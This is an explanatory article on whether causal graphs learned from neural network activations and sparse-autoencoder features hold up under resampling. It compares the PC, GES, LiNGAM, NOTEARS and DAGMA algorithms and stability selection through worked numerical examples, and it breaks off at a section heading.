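# Do Causal Graphs Learned from Neural Activations Survive Resampling?

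## What does an edge in a graph learned from activations claim?

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the quantities inside a trained neural network represent and how the network combines them into an answer. The field exists because people write the training procedure but don't choose the weights it produces, which often number in the billions. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

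Some interpretability researchers use causal discovery algorithms, which come from statistics. Such an algorithm takes a table of measurements, with a row for each case and a column for each variable, and returns a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Medical and social scientists use these algorithms when an experiment would be impractical or unethical. In interpretability, each row corresponds to an input to a network and each column to a quantity recorded inside it. Researchers hope the arrows show which internal quantities affect which others.

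### From activations to features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. In the simplest kind of network, layer l computes aₗ = σ(Wₗ aₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where Wₗ holds the weights, bₗ holds the constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. The numbers in aₗ are the layer's activations. They vary from input to input, but a given input always produces the same activations because the weights are fixed after training.

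Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps one long vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). In GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, the vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers.

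No single one of those 1,024 numbers is special, because rotating the whole vector, and the weights along with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons. So researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space, each with a coefficient for how strongly it is present. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few features, h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … plus a constant, with most of the coefficients c at zero. The directions d make up the SAE's dictionary.

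Dictionaries vary greatly in size. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, trained one with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on any input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a method closely related to the SAE, with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What the arrows of a causal graph mean

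A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, and A is called a parent of B. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the gas level and the igniter are parents of the flame, and the flame is a parent of how well the meat cooks.

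These arrows describe what would happen under interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. For example, if someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the meat cooks but the gas level doesn't change. A is a parent of B if, for at least one way of holding all the other variables fixed, changing A changes B. Whether A affects B "directly" depends on which variables are in the graph. If we leave out the flame, the arrows run straight from the gas and the igniter to the meat.

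A table of observations contains no interventions, only values that occurred together. The bridge from table to graph is conditional independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one is no help in guessing the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if the help disappears for anyone who already knows the third. With three variables in a row there are three patterns:

| Pattern | On the grill | X and Z | X and Z, given Y |
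|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Y → Z | gas level → flame → meat | dependent | independent |
| Fork, X ← Y → Z | meat ← flame → heat of the grate | dependent | independent |
| Collider, X → Y ← Z | gas level → flame ← igniter | independent | dependent |

The collider usually surprises people because two independent causes become dependent once you know their common effect. You can't tell whether anyone pressed the igniter just from knowing whether the gas is on. But if the gas is on and there is no flame, nobody pressed it.

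The d-separation rule extends the table to graphs of any size. A path between X and Z can follow arrows in either direction. Under the definition in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* (Hitchcock, 2010), a set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider where neither it nor anything downstream of it is in S. S d-separates X and Z if it blocks every path between them.

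Causal discovery needs assumptions that link d-separation in a graph to independence in data. Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025) state two of them in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*. Under the causal Markov condition, variables that are d-separated in the true graph are independent in the data. This holds whenever each variable is a function of its parents plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph.

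Causal faithfulness can fail through cancellation. Let Y = X + noise and Z = Y − X. X affects Z both directly and through Y, but the two effects cancel exactly, so Z equals the noise and is independent of X in the data. Faithfulness can also fail through determinism. If Y is always 2X, then Y is constant given X, and so it is independent of everything else given X, including its own effects. A neural network consists of exact functions, so this second kind of failure isn't unusual here.

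A further common assumption is causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.

Even if all of this holds, the data may not identify a single graph. The chain, the reversed chain and the fork imply the same independencies, so they belong to one equivalence class. No amount of observational data can distinguish them without extra assumptions, such as those some algorithms make about the shape of the noise distribution. The three graphs share a skeleton, which is the set of edges without their directions. The collider is the only graph in its class, so the data can determine the directions of its edges, but only under causal sufficiency. If hidden common causes are possible, the collider's pattern of independencies fits equally well with a graph in which X, Y and Z don't affect each other, one hidden variable drives X and Y, and another drives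 Y and Z.

### Three graphs that look alike

Interpretability papers contain three kinds of graph, often with the same boxes and arrows.

The **computational graph** is the network's own wiring. Its nodes are activations, or larger parts such as whole layers, and an edge means that the number at its tail enters the formula for the number at its head. Researchers know this graph exactly because they have the code and the weights. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that, at this lowest level, weights and activation functions account for all of a network's behaviour. But the graph explains very little in terms a person can follow, because in a typical layer nearly every number feeds into nearly every number of the next.

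A **feature graph** is estimated from recorded activations. Meherab and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks, averaged the layer 12 residual stream over each question's tokens, and computed SAE coefficients from that average. They kept the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a linear model in which each feature's coefficient is a weighted sum of the others, with penalties for nonzero weights and for cycles. The remaining weights are the edges, 226 for one benchmark and 260 for another. An edge from feature 18 to feature 40 therefore means that, in these recordings and under this linear model, the coefficient of 18 helps predict the coefficient of 40.

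Meherab and colleagues describe their edges as learned causal dependencies between concepts. However, all 64 features come from the same averaged vector at layer 12 of a transformer. Features at the same layer cannot act on each other within one pass through the network, so no edge can be a direct step of the computation at that layer. An edge could still reflect a causal link between earlier layers. The residual stream retains much of what earlier layers added, so the layer 12 vector may contain one feature written at layer 3 and another that the network computed from it at layer 9. But the vector would look much the same if both features simply responded to the same word in the question.

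Researchers find a **circuit** by experimenting on the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph that is hypothesised to drive the network's behaviour on a task, and notes that researchers often test it with the rest of the network held at constant activations. They usually search for a circuit edge by edge. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes how they overwrite the value at a node or edge, run the network forward, compare the output with the original on a chosen measure, and work back from the output through the edges that matter. The replacement value may be zero (ablation), an average over the dataset, or the value from another input (patching). An edge in a circuit therefore means that replacing the value at that connection, with the chosen type of replacement and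 on the inputs tested, changed the output by more than some threshold.

Circuit faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full network's behaviour, and it is unrelated to causal faithfulness. Experiments don't make the graph unique, either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the resulting circuit depends on how one defines the computational graph, selects the edges and measures circuit faithfulness.

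Like feature graphs, the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have features as nodes, but their edges come from the weights rather than from correlations across inputs. For a single prompt, the edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times the derivative of t's input with respect to s, computed in a simplified "replacement model" with its attention patterns frozen. By construction, these edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. The edges are exact for the replacement model, but that model may reach its outputs by a different mechanism from the real one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also perturbed features in the real network and found the effects generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

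### Stable, dependent, causal

Someone who reports an edge in a feature graph may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the edge is *stable*, meaning it reappears in new samples. New samples can be hard to get, so statisticians imitate them by resampling, which means drawing new datasets from the existing one, either with replacement (the bootstrap) or without (subsampling). They rerun the algorithm on each dataset and record the edge frequency, the share of runs that return the edge. Resampling keeps the source of the data fixed, while a generator change switches the source, for example from exam questions to news articles, so an edge can pass one test and fail the other.

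Another claim is that the edge is a *real dependence*, meaning that the two features would still be related, given the other variables, if one had unlimited inputs of the same kind. The dependence is a property of the network and its inputs together. A model fed only legal contracts will show dependencies between features that it wouldn't show on poetry.

The strongest claim about an edge is that it is a *causal link inside the network*, so setting one feature to a new value changes the other.

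Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such claims on a ladder that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. "Does A correlate with B?" is on the bottom rung and "Does changing A change B?" on the one above, and evidence from a lower rung does not license a claim on a higher one. *Causal Models* has an example that, slightly adapted, makes a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs X, Y and Z, which are independent of one another and equally variable, and one layer with two neurons:

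U = X + Y
W = Y + Z

If we record U and W on 1,000 random inputs, their correlation is about 0.5 because they share Y. If the inputs are normally distributed, the standard error is about 0.024, which puts the estimate about 20 standard errors from zero. Practically any algorithm will therefore join U and W in every bootstrap sample, giving the edge a frequency of 100%. The dependence is real, and a million inputs would only make it look more certain. But if we set U to 100 and run the network again, W is still Y + Z. Setting W also leaves U unchanged, so there is no causal link in either direction.

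The direction of the edge can also be stable across resamples without being evidence of which variable affects the other. U → W and W → U belong to the same equivalence class, so a program that has to return an arrow and breaks ties by column order will return the same arrow every time.

If the table had included a column for Y, the edge would have disappeared, because U and W are independent given Y. But a table of 64 of the 256 features may not include the relevant Y, and more resampling wouldn't help, because it reuses the same columns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes between estimation error (variation from sample to sample), non-identifiability (incompatible explanations fit equally well), and mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. Edge frequency measures estimation error, whereas reading the U–W edge as a causal link is a mismatch.

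A real causal link also doesn't guarantee an edge that survives resampling. The edge for a weak link can appear in some resamples and not in others, and in the cancellation example above, X affects Z even though the data show no dependence between them.

### The network as its own answer key

The argument can go further for a neural network than for a disease or an economy, because the network's true causal graph is known. A structural causal model is a causal graph plus an equation that gives each variable as a function of its parents, and a trained network already has that form. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states this as a proposition for every feedforward network: the neurons are the variables, the layers supply the functions, and the only randomness comes from the inputs, which may share hidden causes. The input therefore determines everything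 else in the network. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can also measure and set every activation with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather or brains.

So in principle we can compute whether a causal link exists, as we did by setting U to 100. Three things make this harder in a real network than in this toy one.

The strict definition of a parent is too broad. It counts one variable as a parent of another if changing the first makes any difference to the second with the other variables held at some setting, however small the difference or strange the setting. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, observes that intervening on individual neurons just reproduces the network's architecture. A useful reference graph therefore needs a minimum effect size and a stated set of inputs, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

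Features raise a further difficulty because they are not nodes of the computational graph. Each feature is spread over many activations, and different features overlap on the same ones. To set feature 18 to zero, you have to decide what happens to the rest of the vector. You could, for instance, subtract only that feature's contribution. Geiger and colleagues had to extend the theory of interventions to cover such cases, and the true answer still depends on the dictionary and the way of intervening.

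The remaining problem is the amount of computation, which depends heavily on scale. With 64 features spread over several layers and 300 prompts, setting each feature to zero once per prompt takes 19,200 runs of the network. Each run shows the effect on every later feature, but it doesn't separate direct effects from those that pass through other features. This is a modest amount of computation for a model the size of GPT-2 Medium. But a dictionary of 30 million features has about 900 trillion ordered pairs, which is too many to check every edge in practice.

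## How do PC, GES and LiNGAM decide which edges to draw?

Testing every pair of features by intervention takes too many runs for a large dictionary, but a single pass over the inputs produces the table of data that a causal discovery algorithm needs. PC deletes edges that fail a statistical test, GES adds edges that improve a score, LiNGAM infers directions from the shape of the noise, and NOTEARS and DAGMA fit all the edges at once by numerical optimisation. All five turn continuous quantities into yes-or-no decisions about edges, so a small change in the data can change the graph.

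### PC deletes edges by testing

PC takes its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It begins with an undirected edge between every pair of variables. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe the steps:

1. Test every pair for independence, and delete the edge if the test finds no dependence.
2. Test each remaining pair again, conditioning on one other variable at a time, chosen from the current neighbours of either member. If any test finds independence, delete the edge and record the conditioning variable as the pair's separating set.
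3. Repeat with two conditioning variables, then three, until no variable has enough neighbours left.
4. Look at every trio X – Y – Z where X and Z share no edge. If Y is not in the separating set of X and Z, make Y a collider: X → Y ← Z.
5. Direct any other edge for which one of the two directions would create a cycle or a collider that step 4 did not find. For example, if X → Y – Z and X and Z share no edge, then Y → Z.

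Step 4 works because, as in the grill example, conditioning on Y makes X and Z independent in a chain or a fork but dependent at a collider.

PC leaves the remaining edges undirected, so its output is an equivalence class of graphs. This class is correct if causal faithfulness and causal sufficiency hold and every independence test gives the right answer.

PC conditions only on current neighbours because two variables without an edge between them are always independent given the parents of one of them. This avoids many tests, but the tests PC runs then depend on which edges it has already deleted.

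For roughly Gaussian data, the usual test uses the partial correlation r, which is the correlation between what is left of X and Y after subtracting their best linear predictions from the conditioning variables. With n rows and k conditioning variables, PC at the 5% level keeps the edge if

√(n − k − 3) · |atanh r| > 1.96.

A result below 1.96 means only that the data don't rule out independence between X and Y, but PC deletes the edge anyway and doesn't test it again. The tests also become less reliable as the conditioning sets grow, so some newer methods use only sets of one or two variables, according to *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025).

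### GES adds and removes edges to improve a score

GES (greedy equivalence search) starts from a graph with no edges. It usually scores each graph by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting linear model with that graph's edges, minus (c/2) log n per edge, where n is the number of samples. The factor c is normally 1, but users can raise it to get sparser graphs.

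In the forward phase, GES tries every way of adding one edge, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until no addition raises it. In the backward phase, it removes edges in the same way. It moves between equivalence classes rather than individual graphs, so, like PC, it leaves some edges undirected.

Under certain assumptions, GES is guaranteed to find the best-scoring graph with unlimited data, but not with a finite sample (Zheng et al., 2018, *DAGs with NO TEARS*).

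We can compare GES with PC by working out what it takes to add one edge. An edge with partial correlation r, given the other parents, raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) log(1 − r²). From the decision rule that Banerjee and colleagues give, GES therefore adds the edge if

−n log(1 − r²) > c log n.

### A borderline edge with 400 inputs

Suppose that we have 400 inputs, and that two features have a true partial correlation of 0.10 given one other variable. The estimate varies from sample to sample with a standard error of about 0.05, so it often lands on the wrong side of the bar:

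| Rule | Smallest \|r\| that keeps the edge | Edge kept, true value 0.10 | Edge kept, true value 0 | Two fresh samples disagree, true value 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, 5% test | 0.098 | 51% | 5% | 50% |
| GES, standard BIC penalty (c = 1) | 0.122 | 33% | 1.5% | 44% |
| GES, doubled penalty (c = 2) | 0.172 | 7% | 0.06% | 13% |

At the 5% level, PC draws this edge about half the time. The doubled penalty gives the most reproducible answer of the three, but that answer is usually wrong because it leaves out a real dependence. So two graphs can both omit an edge simply because the criterion for drawing it is strict.

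For PC to keep an edge in 95% of samples of this size, the true partial correlation has to be about 0.18. PC would need about 1,300 inputs to keep the 0.10 edge that often. These figures are for a single test, but PC may test the same edge many times with different conditioning sets, so the edge's real chance of surviving can be lower. The figures are also for fresh samples. Bootstrap samples give somewhat different frequencies because they contain repeated rows.

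### How one lost edge reverses another

The effects of a borderline decision can spread to other edges. Consider four variables, where W, X and both noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1:

Y = W + X + noise
Z = Y − 0.83X + noise

The true graph has the edges W → Y, X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z. A one-unit increase in X raises Z by 1 through Y and lowers it by 0.83 directly. These effects nearly cancel, so the correlation between X and Z is only about 0.10, even though their partial correlation given Y is −0.56. With 400 rows, PC deletes the X–Z edge about half the time in its first round, before it conditions on Y.

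When this happens, PC records an empty separating set for X and Z. Y is not in that set, so step 4 makes Y a collider between X and Z, which reverses the arrow from Y to Z.

PC also draws a false edge between W and Z. They are independent given X and Y together, but X is no longer a neighbour of Z and isn't a neighbour of W either, so PC never runs the test that would separate them.

| Pair | True graph | PC if X–Z survives | PC if X–Z is lost |
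|---|---|---|---|
| W, Y | W → Y | W → Y | W → Y |
| X, Y | X → Y | X → Y | X → Y |
| Y, Z | Y → Z | Y → Z | Z → Y |
| X, Z | X → Z | X → Z | no edge |
| W, Z | no edge | no edge | W – Z |

Both PC columns show the result when every other test gives the right answer. If Z were the start of a longer chain, Z → V₁ → V₂, PC would lose those directions too, because it derives them from the arrow into Z.

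On the same data, GES first adds an edge between Y and Z, because their correlation of 0.72 is the highest. The next largest gain comes from making Y a collider (X → Y ← Z), since X and Z together predict Y much better than either does alone. After these two steps, the arrow between Y and Z already points the wrong way.

The third step depends on whether W correlates more strongly with Y or with Z, and the two correlations are nearly equal (0.577 and 0.575). If the correlation with Z is higher in the sample, GES typically produces the same wrong graph as PC. If the correlation with Y is higher, it typically draws Y → W and adds a false edge between X and W. A tiny change in the data can therefore reverse the arrow between W and Y.

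The true graph has the same number of edges as either of these and usually a higher score, but GES can't reach it by adding one edge at a time. GES first has to add X–Z, and then the backward phase can remove the false edge and correct the arrows. In samples of 400, the gain from adding X–Z exceeds the penalty less than half the time. With enough data the gain would always exceed the penalty, because it grows in proportion to n and the penalty grows only with log n.

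### Column order and PC-stable

The original PC can also return different graphs from the same data if the columns are in a different order. Colombo and Maathuis give an example with five variables where the only wrong test result is that X₃ and X₄ are independent. PC has to condition on both X₁ and X₃ to separate X₂ from X₄. If PC tests the pair X₂, X₄ first, it conditions on both and correctly deletes the edge. If it tests X₃, X₄ first, the wrong result removes X₃ from the neighbours of X₄. X₁ is already missing from the neighbours of X₂ because X₁ and X₂ really are independent. PC then never conditions on X₁ and X₃ together when it tests X₂ and X₄, so a false edge stays between them.

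This happens because PC updates its lists of neighbours after every deletion. Colombo and Maathuis's modified version, PC-stable, saves the lists at the start of each round and uses the saved copies until the round ends. Both column orders then give the same skeleton, which is missing the X₃–X₄ edge but has no false edge. PC-stable runs more tests than PC and takes longer.

PC-stable makes the skeleton independent of column order, but not the arrows. Two variables X and Z can have several separating sets, and the order determines which one PC finds first. If a wrong test produces a set that leaves out their shared neighbour Y, the order can also determine whether Y becomes a collider. Two colliders can also require opposite directions for the same edge. When Colombo and Maathuis wrote their paper, the widely used R package pcalg overwrote the earlier direction with the later one. They describe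 further variants that compare all the separating sets among the neighbours and mark conflicting edges instead of overwriting them.

In the W, X, Y, Z example, PC loses the edge in one round and skips the test in a later round, so PC-stable makes the same mistakes in any column order. PC-stable removes variation due to column order but not variation due to the sample.

Column order matters more when there are many variables and few samples. Colombo and Maathuis found little effect with few variables and plenty of data. They also ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, using the original column order and 25 random ones. Each skeleton had 5,015 to 5,159 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared under every order, another 1,500 under at least half of the orders, and about 2,000 under half or fewer. PC-stable returned 2,086 edges, roughly the ones that had been stable across orders.

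They then used PC's graphs to rank gene pairs by estimated causal effect, and compared the rankings with the results of single-gene deletion experiments. Some column orders gave much better rankings than the ranking an earlier paper had published, while others did no better than random guessing. A study that reported only one order could have found either result. Like the yeast data, a table with thousands of features and a few hundred prompts has many more columns than rows.

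### LiNGAM infers directions from non-Gaussian noise

PC and GES can't direct the edge in a graph of only two variables, because X → Y and Y → X belong to the same equivalence class. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can, but it needs stronger assumptions. Each variable must be a linear function of its parents plus noise, and the noise terms must be non-Gaussian and independent of one another. However, LiNGAM doesn't need to assume causal faithfulness.

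Coin flips can illustrate how LiNGAM chooses an edge's direction, although LiNGAM assumes continuous noise. Let X and e be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + e. If we regress Y on X, the residual is e, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the residual is (X − e)/2, which is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and is 1 or −1 when Y is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with Y, as regression residuals always are, but it still depends on Y. So only X → Y fits a linear model whose noise is independent of the cause.

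DirectLiNGAM, from Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, extends this comparison to many variables:

1. For each variable, regress every other variable on it and keep the residuals.
2. Measure how strongly each variable depends on the residuals from its own regressions, and add up the results.
3. Put the variable with the smallest total first in the causal order.
4. Replace the other variables with their residuals on that variable, and go back to step 1 to find the next in the order.
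5. When the order is complete, regress each variable on the ones before it to estimate the weights of the edges.

The dependence measure in step 2 must detect more than correlation. Shimizu and colleagues used an estimate of mutual information. *Redefining the Shortest Path Problem Formulation of the Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model* (2024) reported that the official lingam package used a faster likelihood ratio by default.

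LiNGAM cannot determine an edge's direction when the noise is Gaussian. By the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. So when the noise is non-Gaussian, regressing in the wrong direction leaves a residual that depends on the predictor. But if Y = X + e, where X and e are independent Gaussians with equal variance, regressing X on Y leaves the residual (X − e)/2, which is independent of Y. Both directions then fit equally well.

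Real noise is rarely exactly Gaussian, so the size of the trace matters. Suppose that X and e have the same symmetric distribution, with excess kurtosis κ, which measures how heavy the tails are and equals 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. In the wrong direction, the correlation between Y² and the squared residual is κ/(κ + 4). For uniform noise this is −0.43, which is easy to detect with 400 rows. For κ = 0.2 it is about 0.05, which is only one standard error. Choosing the direction with the weaker correlation between squares would then be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. More sensitive measures of dependence do better, but they also lose the signal as the noise approaches a Gaussian.

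PC and GES leave an edge undirected when the independencies don't determine its direction, but LiNGAM always returns a complete order. It draws the same kind of arrow whether the noise is uniform or nearly Gaussian. Choosing the wrong variable early also affects later steps, because the residuals in step 4 follow the LiNGAM model only if the chosen variable comes first in the true causal order.

An older version of LiNGAM relies on independent component analysis, an iterative search that can get stuck in a poor solution. *Computing p-values of LiNGAM outputs via Multiscale Bootstrap* (Komatsu, Shimizu and Shimodaira, 2009) explains that, with two variables, this version estimates a coefficient for each direction and chooses the direction with the larger coefficient. When the two coefficients are close, changing a few rows of data can reverse the arrow.

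Shimizu and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM with the older version on simulated data that met all the assumptions. With 50 variables in a sparse graph and 500 rows, the median error in the matrix of weights (the square root of the summed squared errors) was 2.57 for DirectLiNGAM and 20.61 for the older version. With 2,000 rows, the errors were 1.40 and 12.91. These are favourable conditions. Feature graphs can have more variables and fewer rows, as in the study by Meherab and colleagues, which had 64 features and 300 questions per benchmark.

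### NOTEARS and DAGMA fit all the edges at once

Feature-graph studies also use a newer family of methods that treat the whole graph as a matrix W of weights, where the entry wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j. NOTEARS, the first of these, comes from Zheng and colleagues. For a data table **X** with n rows and d columns, it minimises

(1/2n) ‖**X** − **X**W‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

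The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its parents. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes small weights towards zero. The function h measures how far the graph is from having no cycles. W∘W is W with every entry squared, and the trace of its exponential adds up the weights of all the loops. For two variables with weight a on X → Y and weight b on Y → X, h is 2cosh(ab) − 2, or roughly a²b² when ab is small. It is zero only if at least one of the arrows is missing.

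NOTEARS increases the penalty on h until h falls below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸. It then deletes every edge whose absolute weight is below 0.3, a cutoff that Zheng and colleagues call "suboptimal yet reasonable".

DAGMA (Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar, 2022) uses a different acyclicity function, h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s, where I is the identity matrix and s is a positive constant, often 1. In the two-variable case with s = 1, this is −log(1 − a²b²). DAGMA starts with all weights at zero and minimises μ × (error + sparsity penalty) + h. It lowers μ in stages so that h increasingly dominates.

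The 0.3 cutoff makes some edges borderline, much as PC's test does. With standardised variables and 400 rows, a weight has a standard error of about 0.05. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, an edge with a true weight of 0.30 passes the cutoff about half the time, and one with a true weight of 0.10 almost never does.

The directions of edges are even less certain. Bello and colleagues plot the effect of DAGMA's acyclicity term on two variables that start with an arrow each way, and the arrow with the larger starting weight remains. The data enter through the error term, but for two variables the squared error is lower when the arrow points to the variable with the larger variance, which depends on the units of measurement. If the variances are nearly equal, a slightly different sample can reverse the arrow.

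NOTEARS and DAGMA also become harder to run as the graph grows. In a loop of 13 variables whose weights are all 1 or −1, NOTEARS's h is only about 10⁻⁹, so NOTEARS treats the loop as acyclic. Bello and colleagues designed DAGMA's function to avoid this, but Nazaret, Hong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* that both functions are numerically unstable. For some graphs with d variables, multiplying every entry of the matrix by a small ε multiplies h by about ε^d, so h can be almost zero while the graph still has a cycle. They report that existing methods of this kind perform poorly beyond tens of variables.

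Bello and colleagues acknowledge that, without the true graph to compare with, it is very uncertain whether any given edge is causal. Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS and a fast version of GES on measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in 7,466 human immune cells. They approximated the true graph with a network of 20 edges that biologists have agreed on, based on experiments. The fast version of GES returned 17 edges and NOTEARS returned 16. Each graph needed 22 additions, deletions or reversals to match the agreed network, whereas a graph with no edges would have needed 20.

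## How often do edges survive resampling, and what does survival prove?

A single run of PC, GES or LiNGAM returns a graph in which borderline edges look the same as secure ones. Edge frequencies across resamples can help tell them apart, and researchers can compute these frequencies for any procedure that returns edges, including those that produce SAE feature graphs and circuits.

### Counting edges across resamples

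Researchers typically draw between 100 and 1,000 resamples. A bootstrap sample has as many rows as the original data, but some rows appear several times and about 37% don't appear. A subsample usually has 50% or 90% of the original rows.

They rerun the whole algorithm on each resample with the same settings, because one edge can depend on decisions about others. In the W, X, Y, Z example, losing the edge between X and Z reversed the arrow between Y and Z, and retesting only the edge between Y and Z would not reveal that. Counting directions separately also helps. If X → Y appears in 45% of runs and Y → X in 40%, the edge appears in 85% of runs, but its direction is nearly evenly split.

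The biologist Joseph Felsenstein used the same idea in 1985 to measure confidence in the branches of evolutionary trees. Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner (1999), in *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, applied it to the kind of graph that causal discovery algorithms return. They wanted to analyse gene expression datasets, which had thousands of genes but at most a few hundred samples, too few to trust any single learned graph.

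Friedman and colleagues distinguished two meanings of "confidence" in an edge. The first is how strongly a particular technique supports the edge, which separates variation in the data from the shortcomings of the algorithm. The second, which they called more important and more elusive, is how likely the edge is to be true. Resampling measures the first directly. To test whether it also measures the second, they simulated data from three known networks with 37 to 100 variables. They generated 10 datasets at each sample size, from 100 to 1,000, and drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset.

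Edges with high frequencies were rarely false, and most errors were true edges that the algorithm missed. But the frequency at which an edge became trustworthy differed between networks, even in simulations where the algorithm saw every variable. A cutoff of 0.8 worked well for a medical monitoring network. For a network of word occurrences in newsgroup messages, 0.8 left hardly any edges, while 0.65 still let in few false ones. Friedman and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

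### A bound on the number of false edges

Stability selection, from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability Selection*, comes with a theorem about where to put the cutoff. It repeatedly draws half of the rows without replacement, runs the selection algorithm on each half-sample, and keeps the edges whose frequency is at least π. If V is the number of false edges it keeps, then under two conditions

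E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of pairs that could have an edge and q is the average number of edges the algorithm selects per half-sample.

With 64 features, p is 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016. If the algorithm selects 60 edges per half-sample and π is 0.9, the bound is 3,600 / (0.8 × 2,016), or about 2.2 false edges. The bound falls to 1 if the algorithm selects only about 40 edges. With 226 edges, the number Meherab and colleagues reported for one of their benchmarks, it rises to about 32.

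The proof uses random splits of the rows into two halves, with the algorithm run on each half. It assumes that a false edge is no more likely to be selected than the average pair, so its chance of selection in either half is at most 60/2,016, or 3.0%. The halves share no rows, so its chance of appearing in both is at most 0.089%. An edge that appears in at least 90% of half-samples must appear in both halves of at least 80% of splits. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a false edge does so is at most 0.089% / 0.8 = 0.11%. Across 2,016 pairs, the expected number of false edges that reach the 90% threshold is therefore at most 2.2.

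The two conditions are meant to justify the supposition about false edges. The first is that the algorithm does at least as well as random guessing, which is easy to accept. The second, exchangeability, requires the algorithm to treat all false edges alike, so that swapping the labels of any two wouldn't change their chances of selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann conceded that exchangeability is "perhaps stronger than one would wish" and that nothing guarantees it in real data.

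There is reason to doubt it in a causal graph, because false edges cluster around true ones, which the theorem does not allow for. With 400 rows, PC draws the false edge W – Z from the earlier example in about half of samples, since it does so whenever it misses the edge between X and Z. A false edge between two unrelated variables appears in about 5% of samples.

Later work disagrees about how much this matters. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice but reports that the bound was quite reliable in experiments with the lasso, a common regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) drops the exchangeability assumption and draws the half-samples in complementary pairs. Its bound limits how many variables with a low selection probability end up in the final set. This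 bound holds even for a single pair of half-samples, but it doesn't cover an edge like W – Z, because the algorithm selects that edge often.

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) argues in reply that a supposed noise variable can hardly be regarded as noise if it is so strongly correlated with the real signals that the algorithm selects it more often than average. This is a good answer for prediction, since W carries information about Z, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to read the graph causally. W affects Z only through Y, so the edge W – Z wrongly adds a direct connection. In the network with U = X + Y and W = Y + Z, the neurons U and W are also strongly correlated, although neither affects the other.

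The definition of a false edge limits the theorem in the same way. Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied stability selection to 160 genes of a bacterium, with 12,720 possible edges, and set the cutoff so that the expected number of false edges was at most 30. They counted an edge as false if the two genes were independent given all the other genes in the table. The bound therefore doesn't count edges where the dependence is real but not causal.

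As a check, they also shuffled each gene's values separately across the samples, which destroys every dependence, so the correct graph has no edges. Stability selection then returned very few edges or none, while the same algorithm without resampling returned many more.

People sometimes cite the theorem for guarantees it doesn't give. Pratihar, Chakraborty and Das (2026) run PC on bootstrap samples in *CaSPECT*, a method for finding subgroups of people with a shared causal structure. They attribute to stability selection a bound of q²/2B on false edges, where q is the number of variables and B the number of resamples. For 64 variables, this would allow about 20 false edges with 100 resamples and 0.2 with 10,000. The original bound doesn't depend on the number of resamples. Extra resamples make the estimate of each edge's frequency more precise, but they add no new data.

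### A bootstrap sample is worth half its rows

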